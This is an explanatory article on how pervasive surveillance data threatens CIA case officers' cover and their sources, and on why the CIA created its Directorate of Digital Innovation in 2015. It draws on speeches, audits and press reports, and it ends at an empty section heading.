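# Ubiquitous technical surveillance and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation

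## Human sources, officers' cover and the CIA's digital directorate

Ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) is the pervasive collection and analysis of data in ways that can link people to places, events and each other. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) uses the term for the difficulty this creates for its own officers. Street cameras, phones, payment records and the software that searches them make it harder for officers to keep up a false identity abroad and to meet secret sources unseen. In October 2015 the agency opened a Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), which took over its computing, data, cyber and open-source work. CIA leaders said the directorate would also help officers protect their identities. On June 30, 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), announced in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency had overhauled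 the directorate and renamed it the Directorate of Mission Systems.

### What a case officer does

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is intelligence obtained from people rather than by technical means. Its main use is working out intentions. Satellites can show the size of an army or detect a missile test, and intercepted calls record what someone said, but neither is a good guide to what a government plans to do next. David Cohen (2015), then the CIA's second-in-command, made this case in *Deputy Director Cohen Delivers Remarks on CIA of the Future at Cornell*, two weeks before the DDI opened. A person with the right access can answer a follow-up question about motives. Cohen expected HUMINT to matter more, partly because leaks about American eavesdropping had taught adversaries to avoid it.

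The CIA employee who recruits and handles such people is a case officer. The person who secretly passes the information is the source, whom CIA officials also call an asset or an agent. (Films tend to use "agent" for the CIA's own staff. In the agency's usage the staff are officers.)

According to Cohen, recruiting a source starts with a gap in what the government knows. The case officer identifies people who have access to the missing information, finds a way to meet one of them, and builds a relationship until that person trusts her. Then she asks them to work in secret for the United States. The motives Cohen listed for accepting were money, admiration for the United States, hatred of one's own government, fear of compromise, ego and thrill. The process can take months and sometimes years. Some valuable sources volunteer, but Cohen said that officers cannot sit in their offices and wait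 for them.

After recruiting a source, the officer begins the longer job of staying in touch, passing on new questions, collecting the answers and continually checking that the source is honest. The source may be a dangle, the CIA's term for someone an adversary offers up to feed the agency false information or find out who its officers are. Even a source with a good record may have been a double agent from the start, or may become one after the other side catches him. In December 2009, CIA officers met a prized source on al-Qaeda at Khost, in southeastern Afghanistan. For months he had supplied information that the agency could verify independently, but he was a double agent. He detonated a bomb under his clothes, killing seven officers and wounding six other people.

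Khost was an extreme case. More commonly, the danger is that a local security service notices the officer and the source together, and the source usually has more to lose. Most sources live in the country they are informing on, or answer to its government, and what they are doing is a grave crime there. Often nothing about them looks suspicious. A ministry official's lunch with a foreign trade consultant seems unremarkable until the security service learns that the consultant works for the CIA, which makes everyone the consultant has met a suspect. The officer's cover, the false identity or occupation that hides the work for the CIA, therefore protects the source at least as much as the officer. Cohen called cover "perhaps the most fundamental element of espionage."

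### Official and nonofficial cover

Cover comes in two broad kinds. An officer under official cover appears to hold an ordinary government post, typically in an embassy. The post gives the officer a reason to live in the country and meet its officials, and it usually brings diplomatic protection. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host country may not arrest or prosecute an accredited diplomat, but it can declare the diplomat unwelcome and send them home. Consular and some other government staff have narrower immunity. The weakness of official cover is that the host government knows who works at the embassy, so its security service has a finite list of people and can take its time studying each one.

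An officer under nonofficial cover poses as a private person, in business for example, with no visible tie to the US government. Such an officer is harder to identify and can approach people who would never be seen with an American diplomat. But he has no diplomatic immunity, so if the local security service discovers him, the courts can try and imprison him. The cover is also harder to build, because it needs a plausible employer and a past that stands up to checking. Cohen was already describing a newer form of that problem in 2015, that a person with no digital trail (the records left by phones, payments, travel and online activity) can look suspicious for lacking one.

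Neither kind of cover gives the source any legal protection. If an operation under official cover is discovered, the officer may be sent home within days while the source faces trial. The CIA does not publish how many of its officers serve under each kind of cover, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the agency has shifted the balance between them.

### Tradecraft before and after digital records

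Tradecraft is the working methods of an intelligence profession. Cohen's first example of what a case officer must master was evading surveillance, and the second was drawing information out of a source.

For most of the CIA's history, security services relied on people for surveillance. A service that suspected a foreigner sent a team to follow him on foot and in cars, and perhaps posted a watcher opposite his flat. Before meeting a source, a CIA officer therefore had to find out whether he was being followed. He generally did this by travelling for long enough, and through enough different places, that a follower would have to appear more than once. If he saw signs of a team, he gave up the meeting and ran an errand that fitted his cover. Officers also reduced the number of meetings by using hiding places, where the officer or the source could leave a package for the other to collect later,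 so that no watcher saw them together.

These methods relied on two limits of human surveillance teams. Following one person around the clock was expensive because it took many people, so even a large service had to choose its targets. And if nobody was watching on the evening of a meeting, an investigator usually had little evidence to examine later. Security services did keep paper files, photographs and hotel registrations, some in enormous quantity, but clerks had to search them by hand.

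Digital records weaken both assumptions, and "ubiquitous technical surveillance" is a name for that change. The public learned of the problem before it learned the phrase. In his 2015 lecture, Cohen spoke of "digital dust" and digital footprints. He also used the words "ubiquitous surveillance", but in a passage on how authoritarian governments control their own populations, separate from the part on officers' cover.

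The full phrase was in official print by February 2021, when the Senate Intelligence Committee (2021) sent written questions to William Burns, the nominee for CIA director. In one question, the committee took as given that the agency was working in a growing number of places subject to "foreign adversary ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) measures." The committee seemed to expect Burns to recognize the phrase, but The Washington Times (2021) reported that the questions had disclosed a new threat to human spying.

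Burns used the phrase in his first public speech as CIA director, at Georgia Tech on April 14, 2022. In *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, Burns (2022) asked the students to picture themselves walking to class, phone in hand, past a traffic camera that catches their faces. He then asked them to imagine the same walk in a foreign country, on the way to meet a source who could go to prison, or worse, if the meeting were discovered. There might be close to a hundred cameras within a couple of blocks. He said this was called ubiquitous technical surveillance "in the intelligence world" and meant that officers "are being watched, tracked and observed all the time."

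That description is looser than the definition at the head of this section. It leaves out the ability to search recordings, which are of little use against a spy without it. Burns described that ability five months later at a cybersecurity conference in Washington, recorded in CIA's *Billington CyberSecurity Summit Fireside Chat* (2022). When the interviewer, an Amazon executive, brought up UTS, Burns answered that rival services could use artificial intelligence to search years of old data for patterns in CIA activity, and that this had transformed case officers' tradecraft. The term itself varies, and in a 2023 interview with Executive Gov, a trade news site, Jennifer Ewbank, who then headed the DDI, spoke of an environment of "ubiquitous sensing."

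The DDI opened more than five years before the Senate committee's question. CIA leaders in 2015 described how officers' digital trails exposed them, but saying that they founded the directorate "because of UTS" applies a later term to their reasons.

### The directorate and its parts

Since 2015 the CIA has combined directorates, which group staff by profession, with mission centers, which bring together staff from all the directorates to work on a region or a problem. An organization chart dated October 9, 2015, lists ten mission centers and five directorates: Analysis, Digital Innovation, Operations, Science and Technology, and Support (CIA, 2015). The DDI was the first directorate the agency had added since Science and Technology in 1963.

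Case officers belong to the Directorate of Operations, which clandestinely collects human intelligence and conducts covert action, according to a CIA guide to its offices. The DDI therefore had a supporting role in protecting cover, as Cohen indicated when he promised that it would work on the problem with other parts of the agency. Its data scientists were also to sit in the mission centers, next to the analysts who needed them.

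The 2015 chart placed five units in the DDI: an Agency Data Office, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the Information Technology Enterprise, the Open Source Enterprise and a Talent Office. None of their names refers to cover, but this is weak evidence that the DDI had no unit working on it, because the CIA would probably not list such a unit on an unclassified chart.

The directorate was formed mostly from old components. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024), an official history and overview of the DDI, traces the Open Source Enterprise to February 1941, when the government set up a service to monitor foreign broadcasts, including those of Nazi Germany. The service later became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service and passed to the CIA. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, its staff heard the Soviet offer to remove the missiles on Radio Moscow, translated it and got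 it to the White House. The Open Source Enterprise now monitors foreign websites and social media, using AI to help sort the material.

The Center for Cyber Intelligence, which handles computer operations against foreign targets, grew out of groups that the Directorates of Operations and of Science and Technology had formed in the 1980s and 1990s. The DDI's communications officers claim descent from the radio operators who parachuted behind enemy lines with Allied teams in the Second World War. According to the CIA's web page about the directorate, the data office and the post of chief data officer date only from the DDI's founding.

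By October 2024 the directorate also included an Office of Acquisition Management, an Office of Cyber Security that defends the agency's own networks, and a group called Digital Futures that looks for useful technology in private companies. The chief information officer, the chief data officer and the chief information security officer were all part of the directorate. The Cipher Brief's short biography, *Sean Roche*, credits Roche, once the directorate's second-in-command, with building its annual budget to more than $3 billion. The CIA does not publish its spending by directorate, so there is no official figure for comparison.

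The head of the DDI held the title of deputy director for digital innovation, a rank below Cohen's post as deputy director of the whole agency. Andrew Hallman was the first head of the DDI, and Ewbank came after him. She retired in early 2024, according to SpyCast (2024), the podcast on which she later discussed her time at the CIA. On February 7, 2024, the CIA (2024) announced that Burns had chosen Juliane Gallina to succeed her. Gallina had started out as a Navy cryptologic officer, worked at IBM, and served the CIA as chief information officer and then as the DDI's second-in-command.

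Gallina had left the CIA by late January 2026, when *Juliane Gallina Leaves CIA for Lavrock Ventures* (Host, 2026) reported her move to the investment firm. Five months later, Ratcliffe announced the new Directorate of Mission Systems, which does not have the DDI's offensive cyber and open-source duties. The CIA's current leadership page lists the director, deputy director and executive director, but not the head of Mission Systems.

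## How surveillance data exposes officers and their sources

### The FBI's definition and the 2025 audit

The most exact official definition of ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) comes from the FBI, whose agents run informants and so have much the same problem as CIA case officers. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), a heavily redacted report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), cites an FBI briefing that defines UTS as "the widespread collection of data and application of analytic methodologies" to connect people to things, events or locations.

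The definition leaves open who collects the data and why. An advertising company's records count as much as a police camera's once somebody uses them to link a person to a place. The FBI sorts the data into five categories:

- visual and physical: cameras, or people watching
- electronic signals: mobile phones and other devices
- financial: transactions tied to an account holder
- travel: hotel stays, border crossings, plane reservations
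- online: advertising data from web browsing, social media use

Removing names from such records gives limited protection. The auditors cite a 2015 study in which MIT researchers could identify the cardholder 90% of the time from four transactions in anonymized card data.

The CIA seems to have gradually reached a similarly broad idea. In 2018, Glenn Chafetz, a former station chief, became the first "chief of tradecraft" in its operations directorate. The job replaced a Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance Working Group, which had replaced a CCTV Working Group. Chafetz described this to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, whose July 2025 column is available as Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025). So the phrase was in use inside the agency by 2018, more than two years before the Senate committee printed it.

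The audit's only description of the CIA's view of the threat is that some people in the FBI and the CIA called it "existential". A later passage narrows this to a threat to the way the FBI does business. An appendix on what the CIA has learned is redacted except for its heading, so the public cannot see the reasons for that view.

In December 2022 the DOJ inspector general told the FBI that its response to UTS was "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, then raised UTS to the top tier of the bureau's risks, and a group of senior executives began listing its weaknesses. When the auditors asked for the group's analysis, they received one page of generalities. The Counterintelligence Division had already made a much more thorough study, but the officials organizing the group had not heard of it until the auditors asked. The auditors also found that there was no clear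 line of authority for responding to incidents, and that advanced training was optional and reached few agents. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected the four recommendations, though it promised corrective action. It later showed the auditors a spreadsheet matching each weakness in the Counterintelligence Division's study to a planned measure or an accepted risk. Its requests for more training money for 2025 and 2026 had failed.

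The audit's most serious case comes from Mexico City. In 2018, during the investigation of the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a person connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy and identified the FBI's assistant legal attaché. He used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. According to the FBI, he also used the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people he met. The cartel then intimidated potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them. The auditors got this account from the FBI, and the public version of the audit does not show how much of it the bureau confirmed. If the account is right, the people killed were the official's contacts, and a criminal gang with a hired specialist could do surveillance that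 once required a state's teams.

Local police now receive warnings about the same threat. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), a report for state and local forces from the cybersecurity information-sharing body MS-ISAC, begins with the audit and then covers radios and Bluetooth devices.

### Fingerprints, faces and aliases

"Surveillance" covers several processes that expose people in different ways. Biometrics, identification by bodily features, mainly threaten the officer's false name.

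If a border computer stores an officer's fingerprints when she enters a country, it can match them when she returns under another name five years later, even if her new passport is a perfect forgery and nobody suspects her. Officers once crossed borders with "a wallet full of aliases", in the words of a Wall Street Journal report that 9to5Mac summarized. Where borders are biometric, an officer can safely use only one name per country, and perhaps only one anywhere if governments share their records.

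Face recognition can defeat even a first alias, because a photograph that identifies the officer may already be online. NBC News asked how an American who grew up posting thousands of pictures of herself could work under an alias in China, where networked cameras scan faces.

Disguise used to help officers avoid recognition. In 2018 Aaron Brown, then a case officer, warned colleagues on an internal blog that software would soon recognize people by their walk, and one of them called the idea "threat porn". Ignatius contrasts that reaction with a 2025 study of FarSight, a system that combines face, body and gait. It was 83% accurate in verifying a person at up to 1,000 meters, and 65% accurate with the face obscured. Verifying means checking whether somebody is the person the system expects. Picking one stranger out of a city is much harder, because even a small error rate produces many false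 matches among millions of passersby.

### Cameras, phones and who was near whom

An officer using a real name and a valid passport can still lead a security service to a source. The service needs records of where people were and when. Two phones that are repeatedly in the same small area at the same time suggest that their owners know each other, and a camera may show the two people together.

Phone location data sold for advertising can be enough to expose a secret military site. In 2016 Mike Yeagley, a data scientist who worked with such data, bought a batch covering Syria. He looked for devices that had spent time near Fort Bragg in North Carolina, the base of the most secret US special operations forces, and had later appeared in Syria. He found a cluster of them at a disused cement works, the secret headquarters of the American task force fighting the Islamic State. According to Ignatius,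 commanders assumed Yeagley had hacked or intercepted the data, and he had to tell them he had bought it.

States can combine many more kinds of records. In December 2019, Yahoo News published an investigation of undercover work in the digital age, relying largely on current and former officials. The forum user skybrian, in *The battle to save America's undercover spies in the digital age*, quoted its passage on Singapore, where the CIA had stopped running certain kinds of operations by the early 2000s. Singapore had built a database that combined flight, customs, hotel and taxi records in real time, which could reveal an unusually slow trip from the airport. If the report is accurate, this kind of surveillance was affecting CIA operations more than a decade before the DDI opened.

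Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a conference in Florida in April 2018 that intelligence services in about 30 countries no longer needed to follow officers physically because they could track them through cameras and wireless networks, CNN reported. Nobody outside the agency can check the number without a list of the countries, and it may include places where a service can track officers this way but doesn't routinely do so.

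### Searching old records

Burns warned in 2022 about AI searches of old data, which can make a meeting dangerous years later. Under the older rules, Chafetz told Ignatius, "If you didn't get caught red-handed, you didn't get caught." Now recordings are kept, so an intelligence service that learns an officer's identity in 2026 can search them for who was near him in 2021.

Stored surveillance data exposes officers and their sources only if a security service can search it. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, Thomas Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former case officer, argues that searching now takes much less labor. He points out that nearly all the stored data is innocuous, and that finding the few traces of espionage in it used to take more labor than a security service could spare. Software can now go through the data without human help and flag what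 looks odd.

A hypothetical example shows the power of such a search and its main weakness. A country has 10 million phones, and on any given day 0.2% of them, or 20,000, are in a certain district of the capital. The security service believes an officer met a source there on three particular days, and it wants to find every phone that was there on all three.

If a phone's presence on one day had no bearing on its presence on another, the chance that a given phone was there all three times would be 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 8 in a billion. Across 10 million phones, that comes to 0.08 expected matches, so the service should expect no phone to match by luck, and any match would look damning.

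But people tend to return to the same places each day. Suppose 10,000 of the 20,000 phones belong to residents and commuters who are in the district every day, and the other 10,000 belong to chance visitors.

| Days compared | Expected matches if presence were independent | Expected matches with 10,000 daily regulars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40 | about 10,010 |
| 3 | 0.08 | about 10,000 |

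Instead of a near-certain identification, the service now has a list of 10,000 people, almost all of whom live or work nearby. It can shorten the list by removing every phone that is also there on other days, but this also removes the source if the source lives in the district. The remaining list still includes people with an innocent reason to come on those three days, such as stallholders at a Thursday market if the meetings all fell on Thursdays.

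The search therefore yields suspects, and people still have to investigate them. In some countries a court might throw out such a match, but a security service that detains people on suspicion can work through the whole list, detaining innocent people by mistake.

The work is much easier when the service already suspects the officer, because it can start from his movements and look only at the people close to him. Mulligan gives the example of a case officer who drops a paper cup to leave something for a source. Scores of people in any city drop cups every day, and Mulligan doubts that any system could pick out the officer if he does it naturally. A service can't investigate every dropped cup, but it can investigate those dropped by a suspected intelligence officer, which is why Mulligan expects cover to matter more as surveillance improves.

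### The cover dilemma

An officer who tries to avoid detection by leaving no digital records looks suspicious, as Cohen warned in 2015. He also said that officers increasingly have a digital footprint from birth. Card payments, car rentals and internet searches all add to it, and a foreign service can try to trace it back to the real person. The CIA therefore had to protect officers' real histories and, Cohen said, work out how to create digital footprints for cover identities.

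By 2019 few people could plausibly lack a digital trail. Representative Jim Himes, who led a House intelligence subcommittee on technology, told Yahoo News that perhaps shepherds in rural Afghanistan still had none. Inventing a history is also difficult because it has to match records that the CIA does not control. A consultant who claims ten years at a firm, for example, should have left ten years of traces in other people's accounts, photographs and messages.

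The best-known reported example of the dilemma involves a network of spies in a Middle Eastern country. An unnamed intelligence source told Ignatius that more than a decade earlier the CIA had given the spies prepaid phones and told them to switch the phones on only when they had a message to send. The local security service found the network with an algorithm that looked for rarely used phones.

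The story fits the part of Cohen's dilemma about missing trails, since the precaution made the phones unusual and the algorithm detected that. Heavier use would not necessarily have been safer, because a phone in daily use records its owner's home, work and friends. The evidence is also thin, as Ignatius does not name the country or the year, and Brown, whom he interviewed about the general problem, would not discuss the case. Many innocent people have a phone they rarely turn on, so the service presumably had another way to narrow its list, which the column does not describe.

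Former officers draw different conclusions about nonofficial cover. Ignatius writes that for decades the CIA's default answer to tradecraft problems was to rely more on nonofficial cover, but that officers who use it have become easier to spot because they now need an authentic career history online, with no gaps. Mulligan expects their role to grow, because a service concentrates its searches on people it already suspects, and embassy staff are the easiest to suspect. Both can be right, since nonofficial cover may protect officers better than embassy cover and also be harder to build.

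### A stolen personnel file and a faulty communications system

Two American intelligence disasters often come up alongside UTS, but only one is related to it. War News Updates' *How Chinese Hackers Uncovered America's Undercover Spies* (2019) reproduces the opening of the Yahoo News investigation, which begins with the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. Hackers later identified as working for the Chinese government entered its systems in spring 2014 and, over six months, stole records on nearly 22 million current and former civil servants, including intelligence officials. The US government disclosed the theft in 2015.

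The stolen data included fingerprints and the background files for security clearances. The theft was ordinary hacking, but the data can be used for the kind of matching that defines UTS. A border computer with access to fingerprints stored under an officer's true name could identify her when she arrives under a false one, and she cannot change her fingerprints. The clearance files could help an intelligence service connect people to government work that they now conceal. How far China has used the data in this way is not public.

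In the other disaster, the CIA's own equipment failed. The agency communicated with sources through websites that posed as news or hobby pages, including an Iranian soccer site and one for Star Wars fans. The sites were so similar that catching one source could expose many others. Iran worked this out and began dismantling CIA networks around 2010, and China soon did the same. Ignatius writes that the agency's networks in both countries were largely destroyed by 2012. The podcast Darknet Diaries, which interviewed two of the reporters who investigated the failure, dates the compromise from 2009 to 2013.

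The losses in Iran and China are poor evidence of what cameras and phone data can do, because the weakness was in the tool the CIA had given its sources. A source with a flawless cover story and no suspicious phone records would still have been in danger. Even so, the losses did much to convince officers that the old methods were failing.

### Whether secret meetings can survive

Some former officers think the traditional model is finished. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA officer, told NBC News he doubted that officers could keep posing as diplomats by day and meeting sources under false names by night without those sources eventually being exposed. Ignatius goes further and predicts that human spies in the field will become rare, used only when information is valuable enough to risk two lives. Brown, who left the CIA in 2021 and founded the AI company Lumbra, offers a reason to think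 this decline would be bearable. When a leader makes a decision, somebody has to act on it, which leaves data that a machine can collect.

That argument is weakest where human intelligence is most useful, before the leader has decided or while only a few advisers know the decision. Even Brown agrees that recruiting a spy will probably always take another person. He and several of the other former officers in Ignatius's column may be right that the old methods are failing, but they have a financial interest in that view because they sell technology that would be in greater demand if it were true.

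William Burns, who ran the CIA, an agency built around human sources, insisted that there would always be secrets only a human could collect. He said so in a lecture in England, *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* (Burns, 2023), even as he called the technological change "the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War." *Spycraft and Statecraft* (Burns, 2024) repeats the point and concedes that spying has become "much harder." Both add that the CIA could also use the technology that makes its work harder, from camera networks to big-data mining.

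There is public evidence that surveillance data can expose other countries' intelligence work. Eric Levesque, a co-founder of the data company Strider Technologies, showed Ignatius links running from a researcher in the West, through a Chinese program for recruiting foreign talent, to a front company for China's Ministry of State Security. Ignatius writes that China had left much of its data unencrypted because the authorities want to spy on their own citizens. The internet also lets potential sources approach the CIA without meeting anyone. Burns said in 2023 that the agency's first video on Telegram, which told Russians how to make contact safely, had 2.5 million views in a week. But the view count doesn't show how many people became sources, and tracing a Chinese front company does not protect an American officer's source in Beijing. Burns's reply is therefore a good answer to the fear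 that the CIA will be unable to gather intelligence, but a weaker answer to the fear that its sources will be caught.

Mulligan makes a stronger case for human spying, though it concerns value more than safety. As AI makes technical collection cheap, all rivals will have it and none will gain much advantage from it, so information that only a person can obtain will be worth more. He also imagines a state generating ten fake phone calls for every real one worth hearing, which would make interception useless unless a source could say which calls were real. Mulligan accepts that the total amount of human intelligence might still fall. His future is closer to Ignatius's than it first appears, with fewer meetings and more depending on each. The CIA does not publish how many sources it runs or how many meetings its officers abandon, so outsiders cannot tell whether that decline has begun or how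 far it has gone.

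## Why the CIA created the directorate in 2015

Foreign services were already using digital records against CIA officers when the agency planned the Directorate of Digital Innovation. Showing that this danger drove the decision would require evidence that the CIA's leaders knew of it beforehand, gave it as a reason, and assigned the new directorate to deal with it. Even if they did, the agency might have created the directorate without this danger.

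### From the first review to the opening

John Brennan became the CIA's director in March 2013. One of the first things he did was look at how the agency handled cyber and digital work, which he thought was "a bit scattered". Brennan (2016) recalled this in *CIA's Strategy in the Face of Emerging Challenges*, the transcript of an event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

In September 2014, CIA Director John Brennan asked a group of officers to study how the whole agency was organized. According to Dilanian's Associated Press report *CIA chief announces sweeping agency overhaul* (2015), nine officers spent three months on the study, taking suggestions from thousands of employees and interviewing dozens of people, including officials who used the CIA's intelligence. Their leader was a veteran paramilitary officer whom The Washington Post's *CIA plans major reorganization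 and a focus on digital espionage* (2015) identified only as Greg. By March 2015 he was running the Directorate of Operations, which includes the agency's case officers.

On February 23, 2015, The Washington Post's *CIA looks to expand its cyber espionage capabilities* (2015) reported that Brennan's team had considered a new directorate but that he might stop short of creating one. He announced it to the staff eleven days later, in *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce* (Brennan, 2015). He wrote that the reorganization as a whole was needed for two reasons, that policymakers faced more varied, complex and urgent problems and that technology was changing at an unprecedented pace.

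The DDI had been operating for months when it formally opened on October 1, according to *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) in the trade magazine FCW.

### What the CIA's leaders knew

In his March message, Brennan wrote that digital technology was "posing serious threats to the security of our operations and information." On its own, the phrase could refer either to hackers stealing the CIA's files or to a security service tracking an officer through his phone.

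The Washington Post reported from Brennan's briefing that week that the DDI would help officers evade detection overseas now that their phones, computers and ATM cards left digital trails. Security Magazine's *CIA to Increase its Focus on Cyberespionage* (2015) summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that rival services were using such trails to help track CIA operatives. Brennan acknowledged that the agency had been slow to adapt.

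All of this dates from the announcement, when he had already made the decision. He almost certainly knew about the problem before then. Yahoo News reported that it had disrupted CIA operations in Singapore more than a decade earlier. It is much less clear how much the study group worried about it, because the CIA has not published the group's report.

The theft of federal personnel records probably played no part. The government disclosed it in June 2015, three months after Brennan announced the directorate, so it could have influenced him only if he already knew about it.

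### Cover as a stated reason

At Cornell, two weeks before the DDI opened, Cohen listed cover first among its duties. Defending the agency's networks came next, followed by open-source collection, data analysis and the search for useful commercial technology.

The order of Cohen's points is weak evidence of their priority, though. He had just spent a large part of the lecture on human spying, so cover was the obvious topic to start with when he changed subjects. He also said it was equally important for the DDI to use the digital world to inform policymakers.

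A little earlier in the lecture, Cohen had explained why the CIA created the directorate, speaking mostly about office technology at headquarters. The officers whom Brennan had consulted agreed that the agency was "not well-prepared to leverage the opportunities of emerging digital technology." As examples, Cohen said that staff still could not bring smartphones into work and that the agency had only recently found a way for some of them to take notes on a laptop. He added that threats from the digital domain had partly spurred the reorganization, but did not say which threats.

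In *Director Brennan Speaks at the Brookings Institution*, a speech given on July 13, 2016, nine months after the DDI opened, Brennan (2016) said the CIA had created the directorate because digital technologies were transforming the way an intelligence service works. When he listed its duties, he put defense against cyberattacks first and protecting cover second. Two paragraphs later, when he explained what the change meant in practice, he began with cover and ended with network security, so the order of the lists probably does not show his priorities.

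FCW's report on the speech, *CIA chief says digital directorate will help with agency's myriad IT needs*, listed digital anonymity for operatives and big data among the "key reasons" for the DDI. That reading of the speech is reasonable, but it goes further than Brennan, who said that the DDI helped to protect cover, not that the CIA founded it for that reason.

Brennan's prepared speech a week after the announcement, *Director Brennan Speaks at the Council on Foreign Relations* (2015), does not mention cover, and neither does the official notice that the CIA (2015) issued on the directorate's opening day in October. Brennan had already discussed the problem with reporters, and Cohen had described it to a university audience, so an intelligence agency's obvious motive for hiding its officers' weaknesses does not explain very well why the October notice left it out.

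Concealment is much more prominent in the official history that the CIA published in October 2024. In it, the agency explained that it had needed a directorate to make use of digital technology and to equip officers to work in a connected world "and still be clandestine." When the history appeared, Burns had been speaking publicly about ubiquitous technical surveillance for more than two years. The CIA's undated web page *Directorate of Digital Innovation* uses almost the same words to describe the DDI's current work, but its history section attributes the founding to new technology and cyber threats in general. The 2024 account fits what Cohen said in 2015, but the CIA may have read a later priority back into the founding, so the account is poor evidence of how much cover mattered at the time.

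### Who was responsible for cover

Brennan's March message is the clearest evidence that the DDI received part of the job. In it, he made the new directorate responsible for "the standards of our digital tradecraft" and for the careers of the agency's digital experts.

Setting standards is different from running operations, which the 2015 plan left to the mission centers, Dilanian reported. The DDI might therefore decide how an officer should handle a phone abroad, for example, while a mission center ran the operation and the Directorate of Operations supplied the officer. (The phone is a hypothetical case. The CIA has not published any of the standards.)

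The DDI was to work on cover with other parts of the agency, but Cohen did not explain how they would divide the work. He said that "we" had to find ways to protect officers' identities and invent digital histories for them.

The Directorate of Operations clearly kept a large share, since it appointed its own chief of tradecraft in 2018. There is no public account of what happened when the two directorates disagreed, including the important question of whether the DDI could veto a cover identity it thought would fail or only advise against it.

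### Other reasons for a digital directorate

The CIA's scattered cyber units had bothered Brennan since 2013, well before the study. According to the event transcript, he told the Brookings audience that the CIA could not cooperate effectively with other agencies unless it organized its cyber work better internally.

The DDI took over the Information Operations Center, a secret unit that broke into and sabotaged computers. By then it was the CIA's second-largest center, according to The Washington Post. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA from 2006 to 2009, told FCW that the agency had been waiting for the center's digital skills to mature so it could spread them through the rest of the agency. If he was right, the directorate's timing can be explained without reference to the problem of protecting officers' cover.

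The agency's ordinary computing was another problem. Stephen Slick, a former CIA official, told the magazine that the CIA had never been near the cutting edge in information technology, and that its scientific skill rarely reached the individual officer's workstation. As director, Hayden had asked a group of business executives to review the agency's systems. They found the technology "pretty good" but thought the CIA was probably paying twice what it should. Sean Roche, then the DDI's second-in-command, wanted to retire old systems aggressively and have some of the contractors who maintained them write new code.

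No analyst could read all the intelligence reports that arrived each day, Cohen said, and keyword searches were a poor way to find the important ones. The DDI's data scientists would build tools to reveal connections between reports. The directorate would also press CIA components that had guarded their own files to accept that "all data is Agency data."

Cohen used the Islamic State as his example of open-source work. A satellite picture of its fighters in a city square might not show what they intended, but their social media posts, taken together, often provided useful intelligence.

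Defending networks was also urgent. In his Council on Foreign Relations speech, Brennan cited the late 2014 hacking of Sony as a reminder of how quickly such an attack could happen. Cohen expected the DDI to develop the policies and technology to protect the CIA from similar attacks.

A wish to hack more could explain a bigger budget or a stronger Information Operations Center, but it does not by itself explain why the new directorate also got the CIA's data scientists and its monitors of foreign media. Some outsiders thought the directorate's purpose was mainly offensive. The Intercept's *CIA's New Digital Innovation Division Can't Seem to Keep Its Own Secrets* (2017), which appeared the day after WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA hacking files it called Vault 7, described the directorate's creation as "retrofitting the CIA for cyberwar". The DDI did take over the CIA's hacking, but the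 agency had been hacking on a large scale for years. It asked for $685.4 million for computer network operations in fiscal 2013, according to FCW's report on a classified budget that Edward Snowden leaked.

Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, told Dilanian he worried that the whole reorganization was another case of senior managers reorganizing a place to leave a personal mark on it. That suspicion is hard to test. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the plan was "long overdue" because the world had changed, Security Magazine noted.

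### The dispute over the NSA's territory

In February, The Washington Post raised the possibility of turf fights between the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and was the dominant American agency in electronic spying. After the CIA announced the plan, some experts asked whether the DDI would duplicate the NSA's functions, Federal News Network (2015) reported.

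Brennan said in his March 13 speech that the directorate did not mean "a marked change in CIA's core mission." The agency was putting digital work at the center of what it already did. When an FCW reporter asked him in 2016 about coordination with the NSA, he said that the NSA's main purpose was signals intelligence, meaning the interception of data in motion, and that the two agencies often worked as partners, according to the Brookings transcript.

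That distinction does not completely separate the agencies, because the NSA also breaks into computers. According to the leaked budget, it requested $1 billion for network operations in the same year as the CIA's request. Hayden, who had run the NSA before the CIA, drew a more convincing distinction when he told FCW that the CIA tended to use its access to a computer to act, while the NSA tended to watch. This difference had sometimes caused tension during operations, and as NSA director he had overseen a formal process for resolving it. He described the Information Operations Center as a new way of doing "classic espionage", not as "an alternative NSA."

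Brennan's case for giving the CIA its own digital experts is persuasive for protecting cover but less so for hacking. The NSA could in principle have done more of the government's hacking, but the CIA could not hand over the job of keeping its own case officers hidden. There is no sign that Brennan made this argument about cover in his replies, which were about the agency's missions in general.

### Whether the CIA would have created it anyway

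The CIA would probably have created the DDI even if digital trails had posed no danger to its case officers. It would still have had old computers, too many reports to read and networks to defend. Brennan was unhappy with the scattered cyber units before he commissioned the study, and the study group's main complaint, as Cohen reported it, was about missed opportunities. The units that went into the DDI all had work that did not depend on cover.

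The opposing argument depends on how late the decision came. If Brennan was still undecided in late February, the danger to cover could have been the additional reason that persuaded him to create a full directorate instead of a stronger cyber center. That danger was a problem for the agency's oldest work, and the man who led the study went on to run the directorate that suffered most from it. But Brennan may already have decided, and the officials who spoke to The Washington Post may have been careful not to announce his decision for him.

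Cover was one of several reasons the CIA's leaders gave for creating the directorate. No public document ranks those reasons, though the study group's unreleased report might.

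## What the directorate did to protect cover, and its reorganization in 2026

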